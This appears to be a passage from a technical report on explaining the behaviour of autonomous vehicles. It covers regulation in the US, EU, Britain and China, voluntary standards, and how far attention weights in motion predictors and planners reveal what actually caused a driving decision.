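Mason (2026), in *E-mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-mail Ruling*, then explained how a company could ask to keep an answer confidential. It had to file a motion with a declaration detailed enough to support every claim, a redacted answer for the public, and a full answer under seal for the judge and the commissioner in charge.

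On 30 January Waymo (2026) disclosed the figures instead. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In a footnote, Waymo described the disclosure as voluntary and reserved the right to claim confidentiality for the same kind of data in future.

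The number of stops in the filing also explains little about their causes. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that only an expert's review of each event could establish whether the car had needed help. The overall cause of the backlog was a confirmation procedure that Waymo's staff had designed, so it could be found without analysing a neural network. Determining the cause of each of the 1,593 stops would take much more work.

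In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on 13 February on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, SFMTA complained that the city still could not see where the stops happened or how long each one lasted. City records show that an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way, and that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took more than two and a half hours in total. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city counted at least four incidents in which they had done so. The city asked the Commission to reject confidentiality claims over stoppages on public roads.

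Because Waymo had published the total, the Commission could leave the legal question open. Commissioner Matthew Baker's proposed decision of 4 September 2026 covers topics such as permits, airports and operating domains, but has no section on the confidentiality of stoppage data. The proposal had no legal effect until the Commission voted on it, which could happen no earlier than 8 October.

Waymo readily gave the reason but was reluctant to share the number. A company may be willing to explain a failure in general terms, especially when the explanation involves an extraordinary event, but much less willing to release the data outsiders would need to check that explanation. A duty to give reasons would therefore be weak without access to records.

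### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives itself, and ministers can require the company to share safety information. Withholding or falsifying this information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

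The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. They can require people to give them information, so they could ask a company why its car braked, but passengers have no matching right to an answer. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, and most of these duties will have little practical effect until then.

China relies on mandatory national standards. GB 44497-2024 has required data recorders in new types of automated vehicle since January 2026. A broader standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operating conditions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published it on 30 July 2026 and that it will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

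According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told WP.29 that the national rules build on the draft UN regulation and add more detailed provisions. The provisions summarised so far concern driving behaviour and do not include a duty to explain why the car acted. For example, a Level 3 car whose user fails to take over must be able to change lanes as it comes to a safe stop.

### Technical standards

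Engineers often work to technical standards long before a law requires them to. Four standards are relevant to explanation. They are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding, though a court may also treat them as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, from weaknesses in the design such as the one the Tempe crash exposed in Uber's software. Engineers who follow the standard look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances in which such a weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. Explanation methods can help with this search for causes, but the standard does not require a stated reason for every manoeuvre.

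ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It treats explainability, like robustness, as one of several properties that can support an argument for safety. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish faster and with less consensus than a full standard.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It lists many topics, including machine learning, that the developer must address or justify omitting, but it leaves the choice of methods open. It is written for an assessor who must decide whether the safety argument is coherent.

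IEEE 7001 (2021) defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, certifiers, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, documents and training material can meet the lower levels. At level 3, a user must be able to ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. Higher levels add answers to "what would you do if" questions and explanations that adapt to the user.

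This is a duty to give reasons, but it binds only companies that choose to claim that level. Measuring whether the explanation is faithful is also much harder than checking that the car has a "why?" button. A developer could connect the button to a model that produces plausible but unfaithful explanations.

### Which rules apply when a robotaxi brakes

The table gives the position in December 2026.

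| Rule | Duty | Audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12–14 and 86 | Logs, interpretable output, human oversight, reasons for some decisions | Organisations using the system, people affected | Does not apply directly to driving systems under type-approval law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety evidence, records, user information | Mainly approval authorities | Binding |
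| UN Regulation 157 | Records, takeover warnings | Investigators, drivers | Binding in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety evidence, records, user information | Authorities, users | Not in force before late January 2027 |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Crash reports | NHTSA, and the public in part | Binding |
| California's DMV and CPUC rules | Records, incident reports, published operating domain | State regulators, and the public in part | Binding |
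| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety evidence, shared information, honest marketing | Authorities, inspectors, buyers | Enacted, full scheme planned for 2027 |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Records | Authorities, investigators | Binding |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Safe driving performance, safety evidence | Authorities | Binding for new types from July 2027 |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Safety evidence | Engineers, assessors | Voluntary |
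| IEEE 7001 | Transparency by level, including reasons for users at level 3 | Users, public, certifiers, investigators, courts | Voluntary |

Suppose a robotaxi in San Francisco brakes hard on a clear street, bruises its passenger against the seat belt, and drives on ten seconds later. The car hit nothing, so NHTSA's order does not require a crash report. The stop was too short to count as a stoppage event for the CPUC. The passenger can complain to the company, but no rule in the table gives them a specific right to learn why the car braked.

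If a van fails to stop in time and hits the robotaxi from behind, the company must preserve the sensor data and report the collision. Regulators will learn when and where it happened, and whatever else the company chooses to include in the narrative. If the robotaxi stands still for two minutes and needs help, the company includes the event in its data for the CPUC but may claim that it is confidential.

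In Europe, the approval authority would already hold a file on how the system should behave, and could compare it with the manufacturer's reports from the road. A passenger in a car built to level 3 of IEEE 7001 could ask the car why it acted as it did, although the answer might be wrong.

If regulators suspect a pattern, NHTSA can order the company to answer questions, and the CPUC's staff can inspect a carrier's records. But inspection only gives them access to material that already exists. If the log contains a clear road and a braking command with nothing in between, the company's engineers must work out the reason from the model itself before anyone can report it truthfully.

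## Extracting attention weights from a motion prediction model

An engineer investigating a forecast can start with the attention weights, because the motion predictor has already computed them. Most current predictors are transformers, which represent each item in the scene, such as a car or a piece of lane, as a list of numbers called a token. A transformer repeatedly mixes information from some tokens into others, and an attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that gives one token's share of a mix. At the invented junction, the engineer could read off the weights for the lead car, the cyclist and the parked car.

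### From road users to tokens

*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a predictor from Waymo builds its tokens. Its inputs are the usual tracks, pieces of road and traffic signals, limited to those closest to the agent whose path it predicts. The model shifts and rotates the scene so that this agent is at the centre. When that agent is the ego vehicle, the cyclist's position becomes a distance ahead and a distance to the right.

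A traffic light has fewer measurements than a car, so the model passes each kind of input through its own small learned layer:

$$x = \max(0,\; Wu + b)$$

Here $u$ is the list of raw measurements, $W$ is a learned matrix, $b$ is a learned list of numbers, and the maximum replaces negative entries with zero. The resulting token $x$ has the same length for every kind of input. The model also adds a learned positional embedding to each token. Without it, attention would treat the tokens as an unordered set and could not distinguish the cyclist's current position from her position a second ago.

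Some models give each road user many tokens, and others give only one. Wayformer's basic design has a token for each agent at each time step, while *SHARP* (2026) condenses an agent's history into a single token. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) ran three predictors on Waymo's data with up to 48 surrounding agents and 11 time steps. A model with a token for every agent at every step would need up to 528 tokens for that data, before adding any for the road. A cyclist's attention weight in such a model is the sum of up to 11 token weights.

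A road user without a token cannot receive any attention weight. The model in *Multi-modal Motion Prediction with Transformer-based Neural Network for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Mo and Lv, 2021) includes at most ten surrounding agents, all within 30 metres. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) notes that developers often have to cut crowded scenes down to a fixed size. An engineer should therefore check which agents the model received before interpreting their weights.

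### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the standard form of attention for machine translation. The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices, which gives three new lists of numbers:

- a query, $q$, which the network compares with the keys of the tokens it might draw on
- a key, $k$, which the network compares with the queries
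- a value, $v$, which holds the information the network will mix into other tokens

To update token $i$, the network computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, gives the score $s_{ij}$. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The index $m$ runs over all the tokens that token $i$ can draw on. The output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of their values. Researchers usually stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and write the whole calculation as

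$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division keeps the softmax from becoming too extreme. If the entries of a query and a key are independent and have a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of $d_k$. With 64 entries, its typical size is therefore 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ brings it back to about 1.

### The junction in numbers

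Suppose the query comes from the ego vehicle's token, and the scores are 2 for the lead car, 1 for the cyclist and 0 for the parked car. The exponentials of these scores add up to about 11.107, and dividing each exponential by this total gives the attention weights.

| Object | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
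| Parked car | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The attention weights alone do not establish that the model slowed the ego vehicle mainly because of the lead car, that the cyclist mattered about a third as much, or that the parked car hardly mattered. An engineer who reads them that way might report that the model had missed the danger.

The arithmetic supports a much weaker conclusion, because the weights must add up to 1 and so each depends on what else is in the scene. If the lead car disappears and the other scores stay the same, the cyclist's weight rises from 0.245 to 0.731, although nothing about the cyclist has changed. If only the parked car were left, its weight would be 1 even if it posed no danger.

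The weights also leave out the size of the values. Suppose each value were a single number, with 0.5 for the lead car, 4 for the cyclist and 1 for the parked car. Multiplying by the weights gives contributions of about 0.33, 0.98 and 0.09. The cyclist would add almost three times as much to the output as the lead car, despite its smaller weight. And because the weights are never negative, they cannot show whether an object pushed the forecast towards slowing down or speeding up.

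### Heads, layers and skip connections

A real model repeats this calculation many times. Vaswani and colleagues run eight versions, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, so one head may put most of its weight on the lead car and another on the cyclist. The network joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by a further learned matrix.

The model then adds the result to the token that entered the step. This skip connection lets the ego vehicle's token keep its own information while taking in information from other tokens. A small network then processes each token separately. These operations make up one layer, and Vaswani and colleagues stack six layers.

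After one layer, the token labelled "lead car" may also contain information about the cyclist. If the ego vehicle's token gives it a high weight in the next layer, the engineer can't tell from the label whether the ego vehicle's token received information about the lead car, the cyclist or both.

### Where attention sits in a predictor

Predictors use attention at up to three stages, and the weights mean something different at each.

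Attention in the encoder can summarise one agent's past. *SHARP* applies it across the cyclist's recent states, so those weights can show which moments of her movement the model used, but they show nothing about the lead car. *SHARP* encodes lanes with a different kind of network, which has no attention weights to extract.

In the interaction stage, agents and lanes exchange information. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) puts agent and lane tokens in one list and applies self-attention across all of them, so the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens. The Motion Transformer (MTR), a widely used predictor, restricts this step to each token's nearest neighbours. This restriction gives any agent outside the neighbourhood a weight of exactly zero, regardless of what the model has learned about it.

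The decoder produces the paths using cross-attention, in which the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another. Wayformer learns a set of starting queries, each of which leads to one candidate path. In MTR, each query stands for a possible end point of the path, as *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) explains. The "yield" and "continue" paths at the junction would therefore come from different queries and have different attention weights.

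Some efficiency measures produce tokens that no longer correspond to named objects. In one version of Wayformer, the first block condenses all the input tokens into a smaller set of learned tokens, in some experiments a quarter as many. Attention weights in later layers then refer to these learned tokens rather than to a cyclist or a lane, so an engineer has to trace the weights back through the first block to relate them to named objects.

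### Combining the weights

The weights may also be hard to extract because fast attention software often discards them after use. *VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recovered the weights of a camera-based planner by replaying its attention calculations with the same inputs, and the recomputed outputs matched the originals to within 0.00002. That check is worth copying because a replay that omits a setting, such as the neighbourhood limit, would give weights the model never used.

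PlanT 2.0, a planner from 2025, has eight layers with eight heads each, so the engineer has 64 weights between any one output and the cyclist. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compare three ways of reducing such weights to a single score.

**Last** averages the heads in the final layer and ignores the earlier layers. **Sum** adds the weights from every head in every layer. **Rollout** tries to follow information from layer to layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it for language models:

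$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $\bar{A}^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, with one row for each token that receives information. The identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the skip connection through which each token keeps its own content. Multiplying the matrices for all $L$ layers adds up every route from an input to an output. The ego vehicle's row of $R$ gives the final scores.

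A two-layer example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the model has one head, the ego vehicle's token has no attention weight on itself, and the last layer has the weights worked out above.

| Layer and receiving token | Lead car | Cyclist | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, ego vehicle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Layer 1, lead car | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Layer 2, ego vehicle | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

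In layer 1, the cyclist and the parked car draw only on themselves. The three methods then give the following scores:

| Method | Lead car | Cyclist | Parked car | Ranked top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | Lead car |
| Sum | 0.765 | 0.345 | 0.890 | Parked car |
| Rollout | 0.208 | 0.297 | 0.245 | Cyclist |

Rollout ranks the cyclist top because the lead car's token took in much of the cyclist's information in layer 1 and passed it on in layer 2. That indirect route contributes 0.150 to the cyclist's score, and the direct routes contribute 0.025 from layer 1 and 0.1225 from layer 2. The remaining 0.25 in the rollout row belongs to the ego vehicle. Sum ranks the parked car top because of one large weight in layer 1.

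Rollout looks like the most careful method, and Abnar and Zuidema found some evidence for it. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and ranked the words by how much this changed the prediction. The correlation between this ranking and the one from attention scores averaged 0.29 for final-layer weights and 0.71 for rollout, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But for a language model trained to judge sentiment, where they used a different measure of importance, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

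They also warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. One is that the formula weights the skip connection and the attention output equally, though in a real network the skip connection may carry far more or far less than the attention output. Rollout also ignores the values and the small networks between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout calculation describes, and does not claim that it tracks the model's exact internal states.

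### Huang and colleagues: a map for each path

In 2021, Huang and colleagues proposed a motion predictor designed to have readable attention. It uses two seconds of an agent's movement to predict six possible paths over the next three seconds. An ordinary attention layer first combines information about the surrounding agents. Another layer then processes the map, given as up to 400 points along 40 nearby lanes.

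Each of the six heads in the map layer leads to its own predicted path, whereas a standard transformer would merge the heads. Training updates only the head whose path ends closest to the true end point. This pushes the heads to specialise, so one might learn to follow the left-turn lane and another the lane straight ahead.

Huang and colleagues illustrated the result with two left-turn scenes. The left-turn path had more weight on the left-turn lane, and the path going straight had more on the straight lane. They plotted only the map points with a weight above 0.01, which is four times what each point would get if the weight were split equally among 400 points. With this design, engineers don't have to average heads that belong to different paths, and in the team's own comparison it did not reduce accuracy.

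Two scenes are little evidence, though, and the maps show only which lane goes with which path, which an engineer could often guess from the path alone. The cyclist cannot appear on them, because information about other agents enters through the earlier layer, which also feeds the path decoder directly. If the cyclist made the "yield" path slow down, the map weights might look sensible without showing that effect.

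### PlanT: ranking vehicles by attention

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a planner. The model learned to imitate a rule-based driver, called the expert, in the CARLA driving simulator. Its inputs are the vehicles within 30 metres and two segments of the route ahead. Six numbers describe each vehicle: two for its position, two for its size, and one each for its heading and speed. An additional learned token collects information from all the inputs, and PlanT uses it to produce the ego vehicle's path. Renz and colleagues rank the vehicles with the Sum method, which adds up the attention weights between this token and each vehicle across all layers and heads.

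PlanT receives the state of the traffic light, as a red-or-green signal, only after the attention layers have finished. If the car stops for a red light, the attention weights still rank the surrounding vehicles, and the highest-ranked vehicle may have had nothing to do with the stop.

To test the ranking, Renz and colleagues ran PlanT at each moment without letting it drive, and the expert drove while seeing only the vehicle PlanT ranked highest. They compared the expert's driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for collisions and other infractions, with its score when it could see every vehicle.

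| How the one visible vehicle was chosen | Percentage of the expert's normal score |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the ego vehicle | 29.13 ± 0.54 |
| Largest effect when removed from another planner, PlanCNN | 82.83 ± 6.79 |
| Highest summed attention in PlanT | 96.82 ± 2.12 |

PlanT's attention therefore picked out the vehicle the expert needed to see almost every time it mattered. Distance alone would not have been enough to do this. In one scene, two nearby vehicles were driving away quickly, and PlanT gave the highest score to a slower one beyond them, which the ego vehicle would have hit if it had not braked. PlanT also sometimes wrongly ranked a vehicle close behind the ego vehicle above the one that mattered.

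The comparison with PlanCNN doesn't show that attention is a better method than removing objects, because the two rows use different planners as well as different methods. PlanCNN may have relied on the wrong vehicles. The expert also suits the test unusually well because it brakes for one vehicle at a time.

More importantly, the score measures how useful the ranking is to the expert. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez object that it doesn't measure how the top-ranked vehicle affects PlanT's output. Suppose PlanT slowed at the junction because of the lead car, and its attention weights correctly ranked that car top. The expert would see the car driving away but not the cyclist, and might well drive into her. The score would fall because the attention weights had revealed PlanT's failure to react to the cyclist. A ranking that put the cyclist top would score well even if PlanT had ignored her.

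### What current models keep and change

Yao describes attention as dominant in recent traffic prediction. *LAMP* (2026) still uses MTR's encoder, including its restriction to nearby tokens. Developers still present attention weights as explanations. *GContextFormer* (2025), for example, averages them over heads, draws them on the road, and says viewers can see "which neighbor" drove the prediction.

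Other changes make the weights harder to read. Some newer models build a path piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) picks each half-second of movement from a vocabulary of 1,024 pieces, so a three-second path takes six picks, each with its own attention weights. The cyclist might have a high weight in the pick that begins the braking and a low one in the next, because the input then already includes the slower movement. Diffusion models, another recent type, refine a whole path from random noise over many steps and may compute new weights at every step.

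*SaFeR* (2026), which generates dangerous scenes for testing, uses differential attention, which computes two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other to reduce noise. The results can be negative and may not add up to 1, so the engineer cannot treat them as shares.

In planners that work from camera images, a token may represent a cell of the image rather than an object. *VLG-Drive* divides three camera views into 1,530 cells. Zhang and colleagues found that cells along the car's reference path made up 2.19 per cent of the total but received 12.89 per cent of the attention. When the route called for a left turn, the front-left camera received 36.9 per cent and the front-right 23.6 per cent. These figures show where the planner's attention goes in general. To get a weight for the cyclist, an engineer would have to add up the weights of the cells that cover her, which also contain the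 road behind her.

### Choosing the query, layer and output

An engineer who extracts attention weights has to make several choices, and each can lead to a wrong reading.

The query should belong to the path that needs explaining, because averaging over all of a decoder's queries mixes the reasons for yielding with the reasons for continuing. The right query can be hard to identify. Wayformer's benchmark version, for example, reduces 64 candidate paths to six, so several queries may contribute to the "yield" path. The rows and columns of the weight table are also easy to confuse. Each row shows how much one token took from each of the others, so the cyclist's weight in the ego vehicle's row can differ greatly from the ego vehicle's weight in the cyclist's row.

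Attention weights in early layers are the easiest to match to particular inputs, because each token still contains mostly its own information, but the model may process that information much further in later layers. Late layers are closer to the forecast, but each of their tokens contains more information from other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema found that the weights after the third of their model's six layers were almost uniform. An engineer who looked only at those layers might conclude that every object mattered equally.

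The easiest choice to overlook is which output tokens' attention weights to use. PlanT 2.0 produces separate tokens for the car's timing and for the shape of its path. It uses two of the timing tokens to set the speed and all 20 path tokens to steer. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez add up the weights for all 22, which makes sense for finding objects that affect the driving in any way. But 20 of those tokens concern steering, so the two speed tokens alone would be a better starting point for explaining why the car slowed down.

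Rollout has a related weakness. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, in an image classifier, rollout gives the same result for every class. Similarly, if a motion predictor produces all its paths from one shared token, rollout will give the same ranking for "yield" as for "continue".

Comparisons between groups of tokens also need to account for group size. A road made up of 500 tokens may receive more total weight than a cyclist with one, even if each road token receives very little. Dividing a group's share of the attention by its share of the tokens corrects for this. In *VLG-Drive*, the cells along the path received about six times their proportional share.

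The engineer should settle these choices before looking at any results. In the two-layer example, an engineer who chose the method afterwards could name the lead car, the cyclist or the parked car as the cause, and support any of these answers with a table of weights.

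## Testing whether attention shows what caused the output

A table of attention weights gives an engineer a possible cause of the model's output, such as the lead car. To check it, the engineer has to change the input or the weights and see whether the output changes. Researchers in natural language processing argued in 2019 about which change makes a fair test, and much of their argument applies to driving models.

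### The dispute in language processing

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, moving them to other words should change it, and deleting a word with a high weight should change it more than deleting a word with a low weight. They tested both ideas on networks that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

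They deleted each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the output changed, and compared this ranking with the attention weights. For film reviews the correlation averaged about 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It did not average above 0.44 on any dataset. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word, generally agreed with deletion much better than attention did.

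Jain and Wallace then kept the words the same and shuffled the weights at random. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same output. In one negative review, the network had put a high weight on "waste". Moving that weight to "was" left the output at 0.01, which meant "negative". In some cases, changing the weights did change the prediction. For example, a few words in hospital notes about diabetic patients are almost enough to determine the diagnosis, and moving the weights away from those words changed the prediction.

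They suspected the cause was the part of the network before attention, which reads the text in sequence and mixes information from other words into each word's numbers. A weight on "waste" is therefore a weight on a blend of "waste" and other words. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with deletion rose by about 0.375 on average. The layers of a driving transformer blend its tokens in a similar way.

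Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

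They proposed four tests of their own (scores run from 0 to 1):

- **Equal weights.** They forced the network to weight all words equally. On one set of news articles its score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention had little to explain there. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They trained the same network eight times from different random starting values, to see how much the weights vary anyway. For some of the diabetes notes they varied a lot, which makes the altered weights look less remarkable.
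- **A simpler network.** They gave the weights to a network that sees each word alone. On the diabetes notes it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the original network's weights.
- **A trained rival.** They trained a whole network to copy the original's predictions with different attention weights. It succeeded, though its weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. On the diabetes notes, these weights helped the simpler network much less, and it scored only 0.503.

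The simpler network's results are good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary. But the rival network shows that two networks can make nearly the same predictions with clearly different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the explanation must be faithful or only plausible, and they advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful account. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why a developer who wants faithful importance scores should use attention when other methods exist to produce them.

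An engineer debugging a car needs a faithful explanation, one that shows what caused the output. The 2019 experiments mostly used recurrent networks with one attention step, so they can't show how faithfully attention explains the output of a planner with eight attention layers.

### Masking what a driving network attends to

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested attention in a driving network before this dispute. Their network predicted steering from camera images and gave each of 200 areas of the image an attention weight. They grouped the areas with high attention into "blobs", blacked out one blob at a time, and measured how much worse the steering prediction became.

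On two datasets of real driving, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs had no real effect on the output. Kim and Canny did not regard this as a malfunction because, in their account, attention has to pass on everything that might matter, and later parts of the network determine what does. For example, the network may attend to bushes at the roadside because road signs often stand there.

Their method removes false alarms from an attention map, but it can't find a cause that received low attention, because they only masked areas with high attention. They would not have masked the cyclist if her attention weight had been low.

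Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, tested a transformer that predicted which actions were possible in a street scene, such as moving forward or slowing down. They compared six ways of ranking the parts of an image by masking the top-ranked parts and measuring how far accuracy fell. Because a network may react to the edges of an unnatural black patch, they filled masked areas with the image's average colour instead. They also tried blanking the tokens and setting the attention weights to zero. Raw attention from the last layer did worst with all three kinds of masking. Their own method, which also uses the size of the values and the gradients, did best, but this result deserves some caution because they had an interest in it. That interest is less likely to explain the poor result for raw attention, since the other four methods beat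 it too.

### Removing objects from 80,000 scenes

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran a much larger test that also covered objects with low attention. They used PlanT 2.0, the planner that Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built for the CARLA simulator. Its input is a list of objects, so deleting one is easy.

For more than 80,000 simulated scenes, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez recorded the planned speed and path, deleted one object, ran the planner again, and repeated this for every object in range. They then calculated each object's relevance:

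$$R = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\Delta p}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change in planned speed and $\Delta p$ is the average distance between matching points on the two planned paths. An object counts as relevant if $R$ is greater than 1. The formula takes the larger of the two ratios because the ego vehicle brakes behind a slow car on a road with one lane each way, but may change lanes without slowing on a wider road.

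The numbers 2.0 and 1.5 are noise floors. Reordering the list of objects given to PlanT 2.0 can change its plan even when the scene stays the same. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at the 99th percentile.

To decide which objects to flag as relevant, they ranked the objects by attention score and divided each score by the next one down. They found the first ratio above a threshold, β, and flagged every object ranked above that drop. With β at 1.1 and scores of 40, 38 and 10, they would flag the top two objects, because 40/38 is about 1.05 and 38/10 is 3.8. If no ratio exceeded β, they flagged nothing.

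Recall is the share of relevant objects that the rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are relevant. The table gives the results for summed attention (the Sum method).

| Measure | Straight road, single-lane | Straight road, multi-lane | Junction, single-lane | Junction, multi-lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
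| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

Summed attention had its best recall at a β of 1.1 and its best precision at a β of 2.0, and the table reports each measure at its own best setting. An engineer who used 1.1 would get lower precision overall than the table shows, and one who used 2.0 would miss more of the relevant objects.

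On a single-lane straight road, attention almost always flagged the one object that mattered. But when it flagged a single object, that object was irrelevant about 72% of the time. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute both results to a tendency to flag whatever is directly ahead. If any object matters on such a road, it is usually the one in front, but a car in front driving away quickly may not matter. Precision may be higher at junctions simply because more of the objects there affect the plan.

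When two objects are relevant, recall is close to 50 per cent, which is what a method would score if it always found one and missed the other. In one example, two slow vehicles block both lanes and force the ego vehicle to brake, but attention identifies only the one in the ego vehicle's lane.

The other ways of combining weights did not solve the problem. Last-layer attention had the lowest recall and precision at every β. Rollout had higher precision than summed attention but lower recall.

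### The junction scene

Suppose that the planner at the invented junction responds to the cyclist as it should, unlike the predictor in the earlier example of a requirement, which relied on the lead car. Deleting each object in turn gives these changes:

| Object removed | Change in speed (m/s) | Divided by 2.0 | Change in path (m) | Divided by 1.5 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
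| Cyclist | 5 | 2.50 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| Parked car | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Only the cyclist is relevant in this scene, but the attention weights given earlier are 0.665 for the lead car, 0.245 for the cyclist and 0.090 for the parked car. The lead car's weight is about 2.7 times the cyclist's, so the rule flags only the lead car, whether β is 1.1 or 2.0. Recall and precision for this scene are both zero. An engineer who trusted the weights might spend weeks trying to make the planner respond to the cyclist, although it already does.

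In a very similar case from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's simulations, the vehicle directly ahead is leaving a junction and has no effect on the plan. Attention still marks it as important, but not the vehicle crossing the ego vehicle's path.

### How far to trust the removal test

The removal test has weaknesses of its own, and some of them make attention look worse than it is.

The noise floors are high. A change of 2.0 metres per second is a quarter of the ego vehicle's speed at the junction, and 1.5 metres is nearly half the width of a lane. An object that makes the planner slow by 1.8 metres per second has an $R$ of 0.9 and counts as irrelevant, so some of attention's false alarms may be real but modest influences. An object with no influence could also count as relevant, because about one rearrangement in a hundred exceeds each floor by chance. This was probably uncommon, since no single-lane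 straight scene in the study had more than one relevant object.

Joint causes distort this test, just as they complicated the requirement for the junction tool. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026), a paper from the same laboratory, describes a car waiting to turn left while two vehicles approach, either of which would be enough to make it wait. Removing one vehicle still leaves the car waiting for the other, so the removal test gives both a relevance of about zero. If attention were high on both vehicles, it would correctly indicate what made the car wait, but the test would count two false alarms.

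Their remedy is to start with an empty road and add each object alone. Both approaching vehicles then matter. But this test can miss objects that matter only in combination with others. When two slow vehicles block both lanes, the one in the neighbouring lane prevents the ego vehicle from overtaking, but on an otherwise empty road it would probably not affect the plan. An engineer needs both tests, or a method such as Shapley values that averages over many combinations of objects.

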